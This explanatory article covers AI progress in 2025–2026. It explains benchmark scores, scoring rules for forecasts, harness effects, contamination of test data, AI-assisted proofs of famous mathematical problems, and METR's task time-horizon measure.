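# AI progress in 2025–2026: test scores, forecasts and real-world effects compared

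## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means predicting how artificial intelligence (AI) systems will improve, how widely people will adopt them and how they will affect the economy and society, in terms specific enough to check later. In 2025 and 2026, most such forecasts concerned large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind.

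People use "AI progress" to mean three things. Capability is what a model can do on a test. Use is how much people and firms rely on it. Effect is what changes in the world as a result, for example in output, wages or health. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right.

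### An example from radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes him as adding that AI would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. About a year later, in 2017, researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately in tests than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Companies have since released models that outscore radiologists in benchmark tests across hundreds of diseases.

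Radiologists' use of AI changed less than its capability. A 2024 investigation, which Mousa cites in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, estimated that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. The predicted job losses did not happen. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015. So Hinton was right about capability, at least on the narrow tests that developers ran, but wrong to infer that radiologists would lose their jobs.

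Mousa gives several reasons. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply its training data. Regulators set much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover it. Also, radiologists in a 2012 study of three hospitals spent only 36 percent of their time reading images, though that figure is old and may not apply to the many radiologists who now work remotely.

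AI may still have affected the profession, since demand for radiologists might have risen even further without the software. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) explains that older people need at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, and that the United States has more older people every year. The article does report, however, that AI was not yet easing workloads or costs.

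A tool can also become more widely used without having the hoped-for effect. In 1998, American regulators approved early software to help read mammograms, and by 2010 clinicians used it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms. Researchers who analysed 430,000 screening mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies but detected no more cancer.

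### Terms

Most claims about AI capability rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Scores on it rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent for several models by 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues, and human experts reach about 90 percent. By then the test was close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Scores that level off near the maximum are therefore not evidence that AI has stopped improving.

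A score also depends on the harness, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 programming problems with one try at each. The same model might solve 65 if it can run its code, read the error messages and try again. Researchers also use combined measures, such as the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI estimates the Epoch Capabilities Index from many benchmarks.

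Uplift is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it, and it can be negative. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, 20 breast-screening specialists who saw computer prompts found barely half of the cancers in a set of films, while a separate group who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent. Many of the specialists who saw prompts seem to have taken a missing prompt to mean that the film was clean.

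Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms and people. A review in the law journal Jotwell gives an example in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms adopt the tool en masse. Releasing a product is only the first step. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor report in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after "thinking" models (which reason at length before they answer) came to ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. The share rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began to switch to them automatically. Narayanan also notes that perhaps 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

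AI companies usually report revenue as a run rate, or annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. If monthly sales rise in equal steps from $100 million in January to $320 million in December, revenue for the year is $2.52 billion, but the December run rate is $3.84 billion. A forecast of $2.5 billion would be almost exactly right for the year's revenue and about a third too low for the run rate.

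### Ordinary continuation and the transformative scenario

Ordinary continuation, which some call the boring scenario, is a future in which AI keeps improving and spreads over decades, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor, its best-known advocates, expect AI to have profound effects eventually but think firms, laws and habits will limit how quickly these effects arrive, however fast the models improve.

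In the transformative scenario, AI changes the economy or society within a few years at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes a version in which AI systems automate AI research and their capabilities then grow much faster.

Test scores alone cannot decide between these futures. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people should not adopt their view because a new model disappoints or reject it because of a breakthrough, since their claim concerns the long chain of causes between capability and effect. The main dispute is therefore about diffusion. Electrification raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. But Sarma and colleagues observe that software can reach users almost at once, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and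 that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, might help with its own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that in two months people have hardly begun to change how they work. This is a good answer to the ChatGPT figure, but it does not address whether AI could help deploy itself, and the history of electricity is weak evidence either way on that question.

Epoch AI quotes the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI largely agrees but offers company revenue, which grew faster than even forecasters who expected rapid progress had predicted, as a possible counterexample.

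### How to judge a forecast

Many forecasters give a median and an interval. Suppose a forecaster predicts the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year. Her median is 60 percent, so she thinks a higher score is as likely as a lower one. Her 80 percent interval runs from 45 to 75 percent, so she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the score will fall in that range. If the best score is 70 percent, her median was 10 points too low, but her interval contained the result.

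One result cannot show whether she chose the right width. Over many forecasts, about 80 percent of outcomes should fall inside her 80 percent intervals. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) uses the same check. Intervals should also be narrow, since a range from 0 to 100 would contain every outcome. The interval score accounts for both by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for a miss, so lower scores are better. For an 80 percent interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end. The forecaster scores 30, the width of her interval. A rival with an interval from 55 to 65 scores 60, which is 10 for the width plus 50 for missing by 5 points.

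For a question with a yes-or-no answer, a forecaster gives a probability, and the usual measure is the Brier score:

(p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is again better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that some model passes 90 percent on a benchmark by December. He scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. If a forecaster says 80 percent on five such questions and four of the events happen, his average score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16.

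The formula has a useful property: exaggeration does not pay. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states p, the score she should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is lowest when p equals q. With a true belief of 70 percent, honesty gives an expected score of 0.21 and a claim of 90 percent gives 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review a whole family of them, including the logarithmic score, −log p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened. It is much harsher on confident errors. A forecaster who gave 1 percent to an event that then happens has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible 1, but a logarithmic score of 4.6, on a scale with no upper limit. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses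 the Brier score and its counterpart Metaculus the logarithmic one. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper scores may rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

Forecasts of dates are harder to score. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster gives a median date of January 2028 for an AI system that can do a month of programming work unaided, and such a system appears in January 2027. She expected a wait of 36 months and it took 24, so progress ran at 1.5 times the predicted speed, a ratio called the pace multiplier. If the system had still not appeared by February 2028, that would not have refuted her forecast, because a median date leaves a 50 percent chance of a later arrival. A forecast is easier to score if it gives probabilities for several dates. If she had also given a 25 percent chance of arrival by the end of January 2027, the system's appearance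 that month would give that forecast a Brier score of (0.25 − 1)², or about 0.56.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events an 80 percent chance, about 80 of them happen. Accuracy also depends on distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify which days are more likely to be rainy.

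A single surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, because events given a 10 percent probability should happen one time in ten. When one does happen, it favors a rival who said 30 percent by three to one, which is modest evidence. Rare events are even harder to learn from. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who gave it 3 percent gets 0.0009. The difference is tiny, even though the second forecaster thought the catastrophe was three times as likely.

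Many misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of a flawed forecast than a single miss. If a forecaster's medians were sound and her questions independent, the chance of ten outcomes all landing above her medians would be 1 in 1,024. But questions about AI are seldom independent. One better training method can raise ten test scores together, so ten misses may be only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. They still suggest a shared cause that she can correct, perhaps a growth rate she set too low.

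Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament significantly underestimated how high language models would score on three benchmarks, MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions, underestimated AI progress most. Because the same models improved on all three tests, the misses were closer to one large error than to three separate ones.

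### Who forecasts

That tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. On 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A good short-term record is the best credential a forecaster can have, but it does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

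AI researchers give their views mostly through surveys. They know the technology firsthand, but none has a track record of forecasting human-level AI, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Company leaders see unreleased models and internal data, but they also have money at stake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Investors back such claims with very large sums, but this spending is not independent confirmation, because the boldest claims often come from the firms that invest the most.

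Scenario writers, such as Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describe one course of events in detail. Readers can check a scenario claim by claim, which is an advantage over a single predicted date, but a detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in full. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with a probability of 80 percent, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 percent.

Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine the forecasts of many people. Their forecasts respond to news faster than annual surveys, and Metaculus has been well calibrated on the questions it has resolved. "Human-level AI" is too vague to resolve, so question writers must choose a narrower, checkable achievement. Narrower targets are easier to reach, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates forecast on platforms earlier than those from expert surveys.

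## Scores on individual AI tests

Between August 2024 and March 2026, researchers released five well-known benchmarks that the best models at the time mostly failed. Later models scored far higher on all five.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source Python software. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, then writes a fix. It gets credit only if the changed code passes every test in a set that the model cannot see. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions from specialists in many academic subjects, each with a short answer that a grader can mark right or wrong.

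FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, contains original mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with about 50 research-level problems.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and every cell must be correct. ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to explore, infer the goal and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games first, and that people can solve all of them. The benchmark measures whether a player finishes and how many actions that takes.

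| Benchmark | Best score around launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (August 2024) | 81% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (January 2025) | 37.5% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 54% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

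The later scores on the first three tests date from late 2025. Companies have since released much stronger models, so those figures are minimums. ARC Prize ran the two ARC tests itself. The models' developers reported the other later scores, including OpenAI's 98 percent for Astra.

Scores on FrontierMath as a whole rose almost as fast as those on Tier 4. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best overall score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026, and that most forecasters had expected far less.

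### Why scores follow an S-curve

Steady progress in AI ability produces an S-shaped curve of scores on a benchmark, because the benchmark's questions differ in difficulty. While models are too weak for nearly all of the questions, a large improvement adds only a few correct answers. Once their ability reaches the level where most questions lie, an improvement of the same size adds many. Near the top, few questions are left to get right, so the score flattens again.

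Log-odds make steps at different heights on this curve easier to compare. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, a rise from 2 to 4 percent (−3.89 to −3.18, a step of 0.71) is nearly as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent (−2.20 to −1.39, a step of 0.81). A rise from 10 to 12 percent is a step of only 0.20. Todd says one of his own mistakes was not fully appreciating that going from 2 to 4 percent was comparable to going from 10 to 20.

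Suppose a model starts at 2 percent and each new version gains 0.8 on this scale. The scores run 2, 4, 9, 18, 33, 53, 71, 85 and 92 percent. Although the gain on this scale is the same each time, someone who sees only the first three scores might conclude that the test will stay hard for years, and someone who sees only the middle ones might think that progress has suddenly sped up.

The log-odds scale is less reliable near 0 and 100 percent. On a test with 50 questions, one extra correct answer, which may be luck, raises a score from 2 to 4 percent or from 96 to 98 percent. Log-odds are only a rough guide for ARC-AGI-3, because its scores are not simple fractions of questions answered correctly.

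The S-curve is smooth only if the questions cover the whole range of difficulty. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, had a large gap in difficulty between its hardest problem and the other five. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated five of the problems 25 or less and the last one 50. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five and earned gold medals. Two months earlier, Google had announced that one of its systems had solved a problem rated 30 in another contest. The medals were good evidence that models could write reliable proofs, since each model had only one submission, but little evidence of whether they could solve harder problems than before.

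### Flawed questions and answers in the training data

Some benchmark questions have wrong answers in the key, and some software tests reject correct solutions. For example, a hidden test might require a function name that isn't in the bug description. These flaws lower a good model's score.

Training on a test's answers raises a model's score. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to this because its problems come from public software projects, and the developers' fixes are online, where AI companies collect training data. A model that has seen a fix can reproduce it without working out the problem.

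Flawed tests can also help show that a model has seen the published fixes. Suppose that 60 of the 500 problems had tests that rejected every reasonable solution except the published one. A model that always wrote sound code but had never seen the fixes would score about 88 percent. A model that scored 92 percent must have passed at least 20 of the flawed problems, which would be strong evidence that it had seen the fixes.

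OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in 2026, along with SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. Flawed problems matter most at high scores, where they alone may explain a difference of two or three points between models. They matter much less for a rise from 33 to 81 percent, although some of that rise could come from training on the fixes.

Epoch AI issued a corrected FrontierMath set in 2026, so the two Tier 4 scores in the table come from different versions of the test. Corrections can raise a score even if the models haven't improved, but they cannot explain most of this rise. Even if half of the original answers had been wrong, a model that solved all the other problems would have scored about 50 percent at launch, ten times the actual result.

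### Harness effects

ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest example of a harness changing a score. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

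Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, mattered less than the harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

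On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, scored 7.8 percent, a difference of about 3.0 in log-odds. Many news reports, including The Next Web's, instead compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which came from a different harness. That roughly triples the apparent improvement, to 9.4.

OpenAI had already shown that memory partly explained Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, describes one setting that retains the model's reasoning and another that condenses long conversations. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

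Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for AI agents, claims an even larger effect. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and needs outside confirmation. If it is right, models released before Astra could already play these games almost perfectly with suitable software.

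ARC Prize now reports both the Standard score, which is the better guide to how much one model improves on another, and the Provider Adapter score, which is closer to what a customer can get from the product. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI in this way. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals that the real world lacks.

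### Open mathematical problems

Benchmark problems have known answers, and Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving them and having new insights. Open problems test for new insights more directly, since no model can have memorised a solution that nobody has found. But there is no fixed set of open problems, and a company that announces a solved one need not list those its models failed to solve, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the announcements.

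In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first time such a model had settled a fairly famous problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Larger claims followed, starting in September. Three of them concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before 2026.

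Most of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer can verify step by step. A successful check shows that the code proves the exact statement written in it, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the famous problem and that the code contains no trick.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which would mean that the equations had broken down. OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026). In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force pushes it. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI says it has settled the two that allow such a force.

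About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and reached the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. They also guided the agents by assigning different versions to different groups, giving them an earlier result on a related equation and passing useful ideas between groups. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to write and verify the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing for the solution cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

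Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same question, partly with OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew about their approach. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but in its September announcement it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The problem is the same as when a model trains on benchmark answers, but outsiders can hardly check for it here.

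Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree that the result was correct. But in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the 166-page written proof with the code and found that the two use different arguments. In one lemma, for instance, the written proof bounds a quantity with four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker bound.

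Bastounis and his co-authors also give a simple example of how this can happen. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave Astra a false proof of this claim that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead and asked it to write the argument in Lean. Astra produced a correct proof with the right factors, so the check succeeded even though the argument they had submitted was wrong.

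Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The independent evidence is therefore much stronger for the theorem than for the written proof.

The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute considers a prize only after a solution has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

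On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a stronger claim, that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported on 25 November that their 79-page paper depends on a file of numerical data they had not yet released. Without the file, outsiders could not fully check the result.

#### OpenAI's October results

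In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once; Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

The Lean code also did not always cover a paper's main claim. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Xena's count, in which 290 of the theorems came with code but the code for about 38 of these did not state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run the tests that Xena recommends for AI-written Lean code, so the total counts claims,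 many of them probably correct, rather than verified theorems.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released its model's work on two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Experts could then begin to examine this work.

The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem requires a proof that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It convened five outside physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning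 fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They published about a million lines of code but withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did not fully understand.

In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Peter Woit disputes that this settles even part of the prize problem. The official description excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes further properties, such as the absence of massless particles, and Woit argues that OpenAI has given only the weak kind. Further checks of the code cannot answer his objection because it concerns what the theorem means.

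#### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If he was right, the number of primes stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he said he did not yet fully understand.

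This proof has been publicly checked more thoroughly than any of the other Millennium claims. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities the next day, describes four checks by volunteers. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages, then accepted the raw proof. The volunteers had published their check of the statement four days before Hindustan Times reported, on 25 November, that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed it.

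Several separate programs would now all have to miss the same error, which is very unlikely. The certificate covers the original Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Even if Masullo's proof is correct, Claude's contribution remains strong evidence of capability, provided that neither Alpöge nor the model drew on Masullo's unpublished work. By early December the Clay institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

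## Combined measures of capability: task length and the capabilities index

Models saturate most benchmarks within a year or two, so no single test can track AI progress for long. The time horizon, from the research nonprofit METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, cover longer periods. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a financial testing program run 30 times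 faster, one of the long tasks, takes 8 hours.

METR first pays skilled people, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks, and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the task counts as 2 hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

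Each model then attempts each task about eight times on its own, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the model's chance of success, and h and β are the values that best fit the results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, the log-odds of success form a straight line.

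Suppose a model succeeds on 75 percent of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 25 percent of its attempts at 8-hour tasks. Its log-odds are +1.10 and −1.10. The line crosses zero halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at 2 hours, because 2 hours is four times 30 minutes and a quarter of 8 hours. That is the 50 percent horizon. The log-odds fall by 2.20 over a sixteenfold increase in length, so β is 2.20 / ln 16, or about 0.79. The horizon for any other success rate p is

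h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80 percent, this gives 120 minutes × (1/4)^(1/0.79), or about 21 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of 2 hours at 50 percent reliability and about 21 minutes at 80 percent. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent ones.

### What a horizon means

The hours in a 2-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success can also differ from 50% on individual 2-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over 2 hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the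 rest.

The comparison is also with a person who is new to the project. When METR tried its method on a small set of its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The models performed as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A 2-hour horizon may therefore correspond to well under half an hour of work for someone who knows the project.

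In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program scores every task, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely carry a lasting penalty. He also thinks METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own network. Kwa and colleagues had already listed most of these differences between their tasks and real work, and they found that models did worse on the messier tasks. But scores rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. This weakens Witkin's conclusion about the trend, though only within this set of tasks, which are all fairly tidy compared with office work.

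The link between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it is also weaker outside software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites earlier work that found little correlation between the two for video-understanding tasks and for a broad range of paid work. A time horizon would mean much less in those fields, even if the models were improving quickly.

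### The series and its doubling times

In 2019, GPT-2 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to remeasure recent models.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
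| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The values down to Opus 4.5 date from January, before a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, then added no more models until a new version came out in November.

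People quote very different doubling times for this series:

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the difference comes from the starting date. Horizons grew faster after 2023 than before, so a line through all the models since 2019 is flatter than a line through the recent ones. The original paper's doubling time of 207 days, usually rounded to seven months, also came from the whole period. The 95 percent interval for that estimate ran from 166 to 240 days.

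The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for recent models make the trend steeper, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found a larger effect when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose scores implied a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

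If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about 7-fold for a doubling time of 131 days and about 17-fold for 89 days. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach one working month (167 hours) in about two years at the slowest of these rates and in 11 months at the fastest. The 131-day figure is probably the safest summary of recent progress, because it uses the newer suite and more models than the 89-day figure, for which METR gives no interval. It is also close to the four months that press reports often quote.

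Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the rate of growth hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by letting the human times vary within their uncertainty. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, since someone who gives up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then have underestimated the length of the long tasks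 in particular. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

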